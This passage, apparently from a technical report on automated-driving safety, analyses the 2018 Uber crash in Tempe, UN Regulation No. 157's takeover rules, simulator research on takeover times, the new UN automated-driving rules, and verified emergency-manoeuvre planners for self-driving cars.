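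NTSB sets an earlier limit, at about 2 seconds before impact. This is close to the 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed, so it can start braking later than that. With 1.4 seconds as the limit, the sum for Uber's software is:

time available after first detection: 5.6 − 1.4 = 4.2 seconds

time used before any response: 4.4 (to recognise the danger) + 1.0 (suppression) = 5.4 seconds

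The car had already taken too long to recognise the danger when the suppression began. At 1.2 seconds before impact, there was probably no longer a guaranteed way to avoid hitting Herzberg, but full braking would have removed most of the car's speed. By 0.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to slow the car that much.

An attentive operator would have had more time to react than the software had left for its own response. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just as Herzberg entered the next lane. The operator would then have had 2.5 seconds to notice her, decide and brake, or 1.9 seconds under the NTSB's stricter limit. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much further than the car's camera, in whose video she seems to emerge from the dark only 2 seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving slowly saw a colleague in clothes similar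 to Herzberg's from 637 feet away, though he presumably knew someone would be there.

The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This is convincing for someone who is driving, but a supervisor also has to decide whether to step in. She may expect the car to brake for a pedestrian, and it takes time to see that it won't. Even a second of waiting would have used up much of the time available. The operator in Tempe looked up about a second before impact, too late to stop.

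### The dispute over responsibility

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Tests found a level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood that strongly indicated impairment.

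Marc Green disagrees with this ranking. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that dozens of uneventful trips round the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the NTSB described this problem correctly but still blamed the operator. He objects to the term "automation complacency" because he thinks it locates the fault in the person's head. He has some support from the NTSB itself, which describes people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures and notes that they get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Bainbridge made a similar argument about control rooms 35 years before the crash.

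Still, deciding to watch television is different from gradually losing attention. Uber banned phones, the operator had at least three weeks' training, and she had placed the phone in the console before setting off. Bainbridge's argument explains why she might have missed a pedestrian while looking at the road, but it does less to excuse her for not looking.

Uber, however, had good reason to know that operators broke this rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It usually checked the in-car video only after someone reported a problem, so it may well have missed others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. Fortune (2019) notes that the rival company Cruise used two at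 the time. The second person's main job had been to record events, but a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder to watch a programme unnoticed. Streetsblog reports that Uber acknowledged it had underestimated how hard the operators' task would be.

The operator's breach of the rules can explain why nobody braked that night, but it doesn't justify a design that left one unsupervised person as the only safeguard. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, place the crash among incidents in which a system suddenly needed a person who had too little time to react. The alert fits that description, since it came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help even someone watching the road.

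### What Uber changed and what the Board recommended

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppressed braking, and braked to reduce the impact of a crash it could not prevent. Uber also let braking build up four times as fast. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands so that the car's factory braking system could stay on.

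Uber replayed the crash data through its revised software and reported that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was the company's own simulation of a case its engineers knew well, and it tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Uber also reported that removing the suppression did not increase false alarms, but only for speeds up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe had been travelling almost twice as fast.

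Uber put two people back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department, which it had lacked. NTSB recommended that Uber finish introducing a formal system for managing safety. NTSB asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and to have experts review their plans, including how they would deal with inattentive operators. It also asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require companies testing such cars to submit safety assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. At the time, submission was voluntary and NHTSA did not evaluate the assessments. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the recommendation to Uber was closed in 2024, after another developer bought Uber's self-driving unit, but gives no closing date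 for the two addressed to NHTSA.

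## Automated cars that ask the driver to take over

A car with a Level 3 feature lets the person in the driver's seat stop watching the road, but it has to give them time to take over when it can't continue. The pilots of flight 447 had no advance warning that they would need to take over, and the operator in Tempe had a fifth of a second of warning.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies how much notice the car must give the driver and what happens if nobody responds. It covers systems that steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. When it took effect in January 2021, the speed limit was 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes on its way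 to an emergency stopping place.

### From takeover request to standstill

The car checks continuously for faults and for any loss of sensor range. It also checks that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to drive. The driver may watch a film but not sleep, because the car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues a request if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

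The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand". Before a planned event, such as the motorway exit where the feature stops working, the car must ask early enough that it can stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. For a fault or an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must ask as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
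|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration; suspend films and other entertainment on its own screens; keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warnings and include one the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over, with hazard lights on |
| During the manoeuvre | Aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
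| After stopping | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on and stay put until someone drives away |

At a steady 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in the first ten seconds after asking the driver to take over, and needs another 96 metres to stop at the permitted braking rate. It would therefore have to make the request at least 374 metres before a planned event. At 130 km/h, the distance is about 525 metres. The car may slow down while it waits for the driver, which shortens these distances.

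The manoeuvre should end in the stopping place that reduces risk most "under the given circumstances", which could be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. The Stanford essay's objection applies here too, because under this wording the standard for a stop depends on what the car can still do. After a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or brakes, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet the other requirements.

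### When there is no time to ask

Some dangers leave no time to ask the driver to take over. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself, braking as hard as necessary, steering round the obstacle if appropriate, or both. It must continue until the risk has gone or the driver switches the system off, though it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. Uber's software, by contrast, withheld braking for one second.

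For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the regulation specifies which collisions the car must avoid. The cut-in must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision must satisfy

time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared would just bring the car down to the other vehicle's speed before they touch. The second leaves about a third of a second for the system to respond. If a vehicle doing 60 km/h pulls in front of a car doing 100, v_rel is 11.1 metres per second, and the car must avoid the collision whenever it has more than about 1.3 seconds. A person who has been watching a film can't contribute anything useful in that time.

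The regulation also forbids switching off automatic emergency braking when the driver takes over.

### What 57 drivers did with seven seconds

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested whether that is enough. They put 57 people, aged 18 to 72, in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway until it was seven seconds from a crash scene blocking its lane. It then beeped three times and displayed a message telling the driver to take over. The driver had to pull into the left lane, pass the crash and return to the right.

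Each participant did this nine times, once for every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three secondary tasks. In the tasks, a blue box moved around a screen and the participant pressed a button when its position matched an earlier one. In the hardest version, the participant had to remember the position two steps back. The researchers varied the order of the nine combinations to limit the effects of practice.

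Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made every measure worse. Drivers braked and steered more sharply, came closer to a collision, felt more at risk, were less satisfied with their performance and wanted more time. This makes sense because they had to escape into the next lane, which other cars were using. The memory tasks also reduced satisfaction, increased the sense of risk and brought drivers closer to a collision, but had no significant effect on braking, steering or how much more time drivers wanted.

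The absence of crashes is limited evidence of safety. The 57 drivers completed nine takeovers each, 513 in total. If these had been independent trials, zero crashes would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or one in 170. The conditions were also favourable, because the drivers had practised for ten minutes and knew requests were coming. The car had been driving itself for only 30 to 60 seconds each time, far short of the half-hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail. Other work cited by Liang and colleagues found that tired drivers given five seconds to take over braked harder, chose poorer paths and ran a higher risk of crashing than alert drivers.

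### The last moment to brake

The simulator's figures show how much of the seven seconds a driver can afford to use. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and with braking at 6 metres per second squared:

distance to the obstacle: 27.8 × 7 ≈ 194 metres

distance needed to stop: 27.8² / (2 × 6) ≈ 64 metres

latest moment to start braking: (194 − 64) / 27.8 ≈ 4.7 seconds

A driver who brakes later than that hits the obstacle unless they can steer round it. A driver who starts braking after 5 seconds hits it at about 37 km/h, and one who starts after 6 seconds hits it at about 75 km/h.

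The average takeover time is a poor guide to how many drivers will miss this limit. If 100 drivers all start braking after 3 seconds, everyone stops in time. If 90 of them take 2.5 seconds and the other ten take 7.5, the mean is still 3 seconds, but those ten hit the obstacle before they start braking.

Zhang and colleagues' (2019) meta-analysis of 129 studies, as summarised by Liang and colleagues, found takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. An analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers found a narrower range, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers in those cases were probably professionals who were supposed to be watching the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner who is answering emails would take over.

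In this example, a car that complied with UN Regulation No. 157 would brake by itself if the driver did not take over in time. It would have to start the emergency manoeuvre by 4.2 seconds after the request, when only braking at 5 metres per second squared or more could prevent a crash. The driver would therefore not get the full ten seconds, which apply only when no collision is imminent. The car could also stop in time by braking at just 2 metres per second squared from the moment it detected the obstacle. This would not require the driver's attention, but it would leave a stationary car on a motorway.

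### Touching the controls and regaining control

Takeover time usually measures how quickly a driver acts. In the Delft study, it runs from the request to take over until the driver's first conscious use of the controls. A person can use the controls without understanding the situation, as the pilot of flight 447 did when he pulled back on his stick. The study also measured when the driver finished the evasive action, by completing the lane change or no longer needing to brake, but neither measurement shows when the driver understood what was happening.

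The time to first response is the best documented of the three, and ranges from under a second to almost twenty. For awareness, the nearest figure comes from an experiment with a two-stage warning that Liang and colleagues cite. Seven seconds between the stages gave drivers enough time to grasp the situation, while with nine they paid more attention to their other task. For stable control, Liang and colleagues looked at how much time was left after the first response, which they call the takeover buffer:

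takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

The time budget is the time the car allows the driver to take over, here seven seconds. Drivers who had 5 to 6 seconds left after responding braked most gently, were most satisfied and felt almost no risk. Someone who needs two seconds to respond would therefore want a time budget of seven or eight seconds.

This may not be an effect of extra time, though. Every driver had the same seven seconds, so drivers with a long buffer were those who responded quickly, and they may have performed better because they were more skilled or more alert. No buffer could be longer than seven seconds, so the finding that the benefit levels off after about five seconds rests on a very narrow range.

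UN Regulation No. 157 is meant to ensure that the person taking over is at least looking. During a takeover request, gripping the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from their gaze towards the road or mirrors. A firm enough turn of the wheel also switches it off, but the car can require more force from a driver who seems inattentive, and can weaken an input that would cause an imminent collision. These checks would stop someone from taking control by grabbing the wheel in alarm, but they can't establish whether a driver who is looking at the road has noticed a hazard such as a motorcycle in the next lane.

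### Giving slower drivers more time

When asked, the Delft drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and those who took longer to respond wanted more. Across groups of drivers with similar takeover times, the relationship was close to a straight line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who takes 2 seconds to respond would want about 8 seconds of warning, and one who takes 6 seconds would want about 11. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over.

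Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over in the current situation, then add a buffer. The buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. They suggest that drivers who responded very fast may have acted hastily, which would explain why they wanted more time afterwards. Because the buffer shrinks above 3 seconds, the rule oddly gives a driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds less total time (8.4 seconds) than one predicted to need 3.0 (9.35 seconds).

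The rule matched the notice drivers said they wanted modestly better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13 per cent smaller. The drivers never experienced an adjusted time budget, so the result doesn't show that anyone would take over more safely. Too much notice can also do harm if drivers treat the request as a false alarm or go back to what they were doing.

The larger obstacle is that the car can't warn the driver about something it hasn't detected. Liang and colleagues intend their method mainly for situations that are not time-critical, such as a known limit of the automation ahead. When another vehicle suddenly cuts in, they expect the car to act or ask the driver to take over immediately. Adaptive timing could make ordinary handovers smoother, but it offers little protection against events that invalidate the car's plan within a second or two.

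### The new UN rules and the "fallback user"

The rules that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026 cover all automated driving systems, not just driverless ones. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. However, a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), issued on 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the new regulation, No. 185. It will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object. Otherwise, the earliest it can enter into force is the end of January 2027.

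The rules divide automated features into those that depend on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to drive when the system asks, and those that do not, although people may still be on board. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal to clarify that both types must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. According to a separate drafting note, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the working group had not fully explored how the two types' fallbacks would differ.

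Before it hands over control, the system must judge whether the user is "suitably engaged". The criteria in the approved text are contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of proposed amendments. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want a test that would accept a user who is in a position to operate the controls and has responded appropriately to the handover. This would come closer to testing whether the user can drive.

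The same group proposes that the car should reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and take full control back if the person isn't driving safely. If the available time runs out and the person still isn't suitably engaged, the car would have to cancel the handover and stop. They also note that the approved text doesn't clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. This is a serious gap in a rule about time, because nobody can tell whether a driver had long enough without knowing when the handover began.

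During the final drafting in May 2026, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new term is not yet firmly defined. In September the United Kingdom listed its definition among the open questions, along with how to assess the risk and what the system must do after stopping.

Regulation No. 157 sets a single ten-second limit for the handover. The new rules rely more on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe, than on fixed tests with pass marks. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group described them this way in March 2026, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Unlike a single time limit, a safety case can account for the few drivers who take much longer to respond, but this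 depends on the manufacturer having good data about them and on an assessor who knows to ask for it.

### Whether to build Level 3 at all

The case for Level 3 is strongest when the alternative is Level 2. A Level 2 driver has to supervise for hours, and UN rules for such systems leave the driver responsible throughout. The Tempe crash showed how badly human supervision can fail. A Level 3 driver only has to respond to an alarm, which people do far more reliably than they watch for rare failures. The car has to handle the first seconds of an emergency, and it stops if the driver doesn't respond.

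Level 3 also lets a manufacturer offer automation before the car can handle everything on its route. A person can follow a police officer's hand signals or find a way through confusing roadworks, and every successful takeover avoids a stop on a motorway. It is reasonable to ask a driver to take over when they are awake and have half a minute's notice of an exit.

Critics of Level 3 can draw on Bainbridge's argument, since a better system would give its owner less practice and harder takeovers. Besides answering takeover requests, the user is expected to be receptive to vehicle failures that affect driving, according to SAE's table, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. Someone absorbed in a film would have trouble noticing that the steering feels wrong.

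A more basic objection is that a properly designed Level 3 car hardly needs the driver in critical situations. It must already brake for stationary traffic, avoid vehicles that cut in and stop by itself if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. The remaining step to Level 4 is to make that stop dependable enough that no one has to intervene. The car could still offer the driver control, but safety would not depend on the driver accepting it. The new UN rules allow this, because they let manufacturers fit features that need no fallback user to cars carrying people.

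That remaining step may be a long one, because a car that can stop in its own lane after ten seconds is much easier to build than one that can reach a hard shoulder with a damaged sensor. Until manufacturers can build the second, skipping Level 3 could mean more years of Level 2. The choice therefore depends on how often a takeover prevents a dangerous stop and how often it causes a crash that the car would have avoided by itself. Simulator studies can't supply either figure. Those figures would have to come from ordinary owners after long uneventful drives, with data on the slowest responses as well as the average.

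## A car that always keeps a checked emergency manoeuvre ready

A car that does not rely on its driver must be able to stop safely by itself, even when its planning software has made a mistake. Nobody can yet prove such software correct for every situation on the road, particularly software trained by machine learning. Engineers can try to prove the narrower claim that the car never follows a plan without also having a safe way to abandon it.

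### A trusted controller behind an unproven one

This approach builds on the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unproven controller, a simple trusted one and a monitor that switches between them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified program checks that the items are in order and that none is missing or altered. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

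A vehicle's monitor often can't determine whether a command is correct, but it can check whether the command would leave the vehicle in a state that the simple controller can handle. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

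Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the term runtime assurance for the wider family of mechanisms that check a main controller's commands during operation and override them if necessary. They count the F-16's Auto GCAS as one, with the pilot as the main controller. They also explain why the override has to come before anything has gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not yet hit anything, but braking at 8 metres per second squared it would need about 125 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the hardest available braking, the car is safe only while

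v² ≤ 2 × a × d

The monitor therefore has to switch before this inequality fails, allowing for the brake delay and the distance the car travels before the next check.

Because the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and her co-authors warn that the monitor is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. Zheng and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of racing cars by Oh and others, add that if the controller learns from experience, a filter that always corrects its mistakes can prevent it from learning to avoid them.

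The trusted controller is the difficult part on a public road, because no single braking rule is safe for every road layout and arrangement of traffic. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces the requirement to prove the backup safe in advance with checks during operation. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or computer-controlled machines.) Researchers at the Technical University of Munich do something similar for cars. Their software computes and checks a new emergency manoeuvre for the car's current situation several times a second.

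### Checking a plan before driving it

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aim for a property they call legal safety. A car has it if it never causes an accident, even though other road users may do anything that traffic rules allow. The algorithm appears in detail in a 2021 paper by Pek and Althoff, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The software sits between the planner and the controls, and in each planning cycle it does the following:

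1. It predicts every place that each nearby road user could lawfully occupy at each moment over the next few seconds.
2. It compares the planner's intended path with those places and finds the last point on the path from which the car could still escape.
3. It computes an emergency path from that point to a safe stop, by braking if possible and otherwise by swerving into the next lane or onto the shoulder.
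4. It accepts the new plan only if both the intended path up to that point and the emergency path avoid all the predicted places. Otherwise, the car keeps the plan it accepted earlier and follows that plan's emergency path when it reaches it.

Step 1 is called set-based prediction. An ordinary planner predicts the most likely movement of each road user, and its plan may fail if someone does something else. For example, when Uber's software in Tempe mistook Herzberg for a vehicle in the next lane, a set-based prediction would also have covered the test car's lane, because vehicles may lawfully change lanes.

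The sets of positions that other road users could reach grow quickly. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, it could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of road after one second and a 20-metre stretch after two. The sets would eventually block the whole road, so a plan checked far enough ahead would almost always fail. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore check only the first part of the intended path and the emergency path that follows it. The car can check the rest of the journey later, when new measurements have narrowed the possibilities.

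### Why a lawful surprise cannot trap the car

Pek and Althoff sketch a proof by induction that the car always has a safe option. They show that it has one at the start, and that if it has one in any planning cycle, it also has one in the next.

The car starts at a standstill. It may drive off only if the first plan passes the check; otherwise, its emergency path is to stay where it is. Once the car is following an accepted plan, the planner proposes another in the next cycle. If the new plan passes, the car has a new emergency path. If it fails, the car still has the old one, which the software checked all the way to a standstill against everything other road users could lawfully do. The predicted sets already included anything they have lawfully done since then, so it can't have blocked the path.

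The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the planner, because a bad planner produces plans that fail the check, and the car stops more often. The proof also requires the emergency path to end somewhere the car can stay indefinitely, because a path that is only free of collisions for five seconds might end just before a crash. Pek and Althoff call the states that meet this condition invariably safe. They count a state as safe if the car is far enough behind the vehicle in front either to brake in time, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop, or to swerve into a neighbouring lane.

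### The last point before a hidden crossing

To stop for a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act and braking of 8 metres per second squared, needs

10 × 0.3 + 10² / (2 × 8) = 3 + 6.25 = 9.25 metres

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it comes into view, but a parked lorry could hide a pedestrian who is crossing the road ahead. The software must therefore treat the hidden area as occupied. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that do this by placing phantom obstacles in their blind spots.

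The car can then accept a plan to keep driving at 10 metres per second until it is 9.25 metres from the crossing and brake from there. It must reject a plan to wait until 8 metres to brake, because it would still be doing about 16 km/h when it reached the crossing. If the view opens earlier and nobody is close enough to step out, the software can accept a new plan to drive on, but it must do so before the 9.25-metre point or the car starts its emergency stop. The calculation takes about 36 milliseconds on average, during which the car covers about 0.4 metres, so the software has to start calculating slightly before the deadline. If the crossing turns out to be clear once the car is braking, the software can accept a new plan and the car can speed up again.

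At 5 metres per second, the car would need only 3.1 metres to stop, so it could get much closer to the crossing and see more of it before having to decide. With weaker braking, it would have to decide from further away. Pek and Althoff limited their test car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, which raises the stopping distance at 10 metres per second to 15.5 metres. They allowed sideways acceleration of up to 8 metres per second squared, which let the car swerve round a stationary obstacle from 12.4 metres away. It could therefore wait longer before swerving than before braking, if the next lane was free.

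### Tests on a real car and in recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and report that the car remained safe in all of them. They describe three in detail.

| Hazard | Intended plan | Emergency path | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam car standing in the lane | Random speeds and swerves, ignoring the foam car | Brake to a stop just in front of it | 13 ms |
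| Simulated car cuts in and brakes hard | Continue at about 12.6 m/s | Swerve onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
| Foam pedestrian, with simulated walking at 1.5 m/s | Accelerate to 13.9 m/s | Swerve into the next lane, then stop | 23 ms |

The researchers designed the planner in the foam-car experiment to behave badly, so the experiment is a good test of the claim that the planner's quality doesn't matter. The experiments also show that a real car can follow the emergency paths. They provide much weaker evidence of how the method copes with people, because the researchers chose how the other car and the pedestrian would move.

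Pek and Manzinger's 2020 study simulated a car in critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its planner did not account for other road users. Althoff, quoted in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, said the simulations showed no loss of driving performance. Pek reports in his 2020 doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, that people who tried the safety layer with an adaptive cruise control felt safer and more comfortable. All of these assessments come from the developers.

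To estimate how often a car would use the emergency path, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon commuter traffic. A person drove, and the researchers applied the check to the driver's inputs afterwards. On the drive with the most failures, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) failed. The drives averaged about 23 minutes, so these failures would amount to roughly 23 seconds of driving.

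Going by the published percentages, 47 of the 101 failures were justified. In 26 the driver was too close to the vehicle in front, in 18 the car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 the software lacked information about who had right of way, and in 14 the solver failed to find an emergency path. The remaining seven came from one vehicle that turned into a car park outside the mapped area. The software could no longer identify which road that vehicle was on and treated it as able to go anywhere.

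The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed immediately. However, at the average speed of the drives, slowing that much in that time means braking at about 2 metres per second squared. Passengers might well feel that, and a driver close behind would have to react. An automated planner might fail the check at a different rate from a human driver.

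On average, the prediction took 20.1 milliseconds to compute and the emergency path took 16.1, on a processor running well below its normal speed. An occasional slow calculation isn't dangerous, because the car still has its previous plan, but it may make the car brake unnecessarily.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Legal safety covers only crashes that the car causes, but a crash that someone else causes can be just as bad. Pek and Althoff point out that if a collision happens, they can show that another road user broke the rules. This might settle who was to blame, but it would not protect the passengers.

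The assumption that other drivers follow the rules matters most for traffic behind the car. When the car stays in its lane, the emergency planner ignores vehicles following it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. A tailgating lorry can therefore hit the car during an emergency stop that passed every check. Under the same assumption, a car stopped in a traffic lane counts as safe. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that the emergency manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when others don't follow the rules.

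Pek, Koschi and Althoff partly deal with unlawful behaviour by no longer assuming that a road user will obey a rule once they have broken it. If a car is driving the wrong way down a lane, for example, the software allows for it to continue doing so. This helps only if the violation is visible early enough for the software to respond. A driver who runs a red light at the last moment may already have made every emergency path unsafe.

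Even lawful behaviour can fall outside the predicted sets if the settings are wrong. In the 2021 experiments, the prediction capped pedestrians' assumed speed at 2 metres per second, a brisk walk. A child running across a zebra crossing would exceed that speed without breaking any rule. The software could raise the limit after detecting the running child, but until then the predicted set would be too small. More generous settings would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

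An undetected object is a harder problem, because it doesn't appear in any set. The method can allow for errors in a detected object's measured position or speed. But the planner and the safety check use the same model of the surroundings, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the software may approve a path straight through her. The proof rules out certain planning errors, but it assumes that detection is correct.

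This approach also assumes that the car can carry out the emergency manoeuvre. Pek, Koschi and Althoff store the latest checked path in redundant memory, so the car can still follow it if the computer that plans new paths fails. The brakes, the steering and the controller that follows the path still have to work. If the brakes suddenly deliver only 4 metres per second squared when the plan assumed 8, the car in the crossing example starts braking at the planned point but still reaches the crossing at about 25 km/h. If the brakes fail completely, the car cannot follow the stored path.

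Engineers can prepare other manoeuvres for such faults if the car can recognise them. Zheng and colleagues mention a "blind safe stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors after a power failure cuts off external positioning. They also mention a planner that finds a stopping path when the power steering is weak.

### Planning several branches before the uncertainty resolves

The Munich method prepares one emergency path that is safe whatever other road users lawfully do. A planner can instead prepare different continuations for different futures and choose between them once it has more information. Zheng and colleagues call this approach "proactive", and use "reactive" for methods that respond after the system has identified its mode, meaning which of the possible situations applies.

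A branching planner builds a tree. All branches begin with the same stretch of driving and separate at the moment when the car expects to be able to tell the futures apart. If u_b(k) is the command on branch b at time step k, and τ is the first step at which the car can distinguish branches b and c, then

u_b(k) = u_c(k) for every k < τ

This prevents the planner from acting on information it doesn't have yet. The planner then searches for the commands with the lowest total penalty for things like delay and discomfort. It gives likely branches more weight, but every branch must be safe, however unlikely.

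Suppose that the lorry hides the crossing until the car is 6 metres away. If the car continued at 10 metres per second, it would have to begin an emergency stop 9.25 metres away, before it could see whether anyone was there. With the same brakes and delay, it can stop within 6 metres only if it is travelling at about 7.7 metres per second or less. A branching planner could therefore start braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, about 16 metres before the crossing. Once the car could see the crossing, it could drive on if the way was clear and brake hard if it was not. This slows the car a little every time, but it avoids emergency stops when the crossing is empty.

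| | Reactive methods | Branching plans |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Varies; worst-case checks and fixed backups can make the car very cautious | Usually less, because the car can delay its choice; a wide tree can still make it cautious |
| Computing cost | Mostly before the journey, with a quick check on the road | Mostly on the road; rises steeply with the number and length of branches |
| Strength of guarantee | Can hold indefinitely if the model is right, detection is timely and a safe command exists | Covers only the futures in the tree, and only as far ahead as the car plans, unless every branch ends in a state already known to be safe |

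Zheng and colleagues class Pek and Althoff's method as reactive, but it fits the category only partly. It does its main calculations while the car is driving, and it prepares the emergency path before it is clear whether the car will need it. Like other reactive methods, though, it simultaneously guards against every future it allows for, so it can be more cautious than a branching plan.

The choice also depends on the kind of event. When a sensor or actuator fails, the car needs to stabilise itself or stop quickly, and there is usually little to gain from planning for several possible futures. Such planning is more useful when another driver's intentions are uncertain, because they become clearer with time and the car's own behaviour can influence them. A reactive system that treats every possible move by that driver as an immediate threat may never get through a busy junction.

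Designers can also combine the two by requiring every branch to end in a state from which a reactive fallback is known to work. The planner can then look only a few seconds ahead without leading the car into a situation it can't safely escape. Zheng and colleagues review several results along these lines from 2025 and 2026. Geurts and others (2025) give a merging car two safe end states, one ahead of another vehicle and one behind it, and prove that under their assumptions the planner can always find a next step. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) compute where hidden road users could be and guarantee that the car can brake for them, without making it drive as if someone were always there.

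Computing time has also fallen. Planners that Zheng and some of the same colleagues published in 2026 divide the tree into smaller problems and solve them in parallel, which takes tens of milliseconds in dense traffic with blocked views. The speed still depends on careful tuning. CoPlanner, another system from 2026, uses a generative model to produce a shared opening stretch and several continuations, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe plan will still exist in the next cycle. Faster solvers don't stop the tree from growing. With three possible actions for each of five nearby drivers, there are 243 combinations at a single decision point, so the planner has to discard most of them and may discard the one that happens.

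## Monitors for robots controlled by learned models

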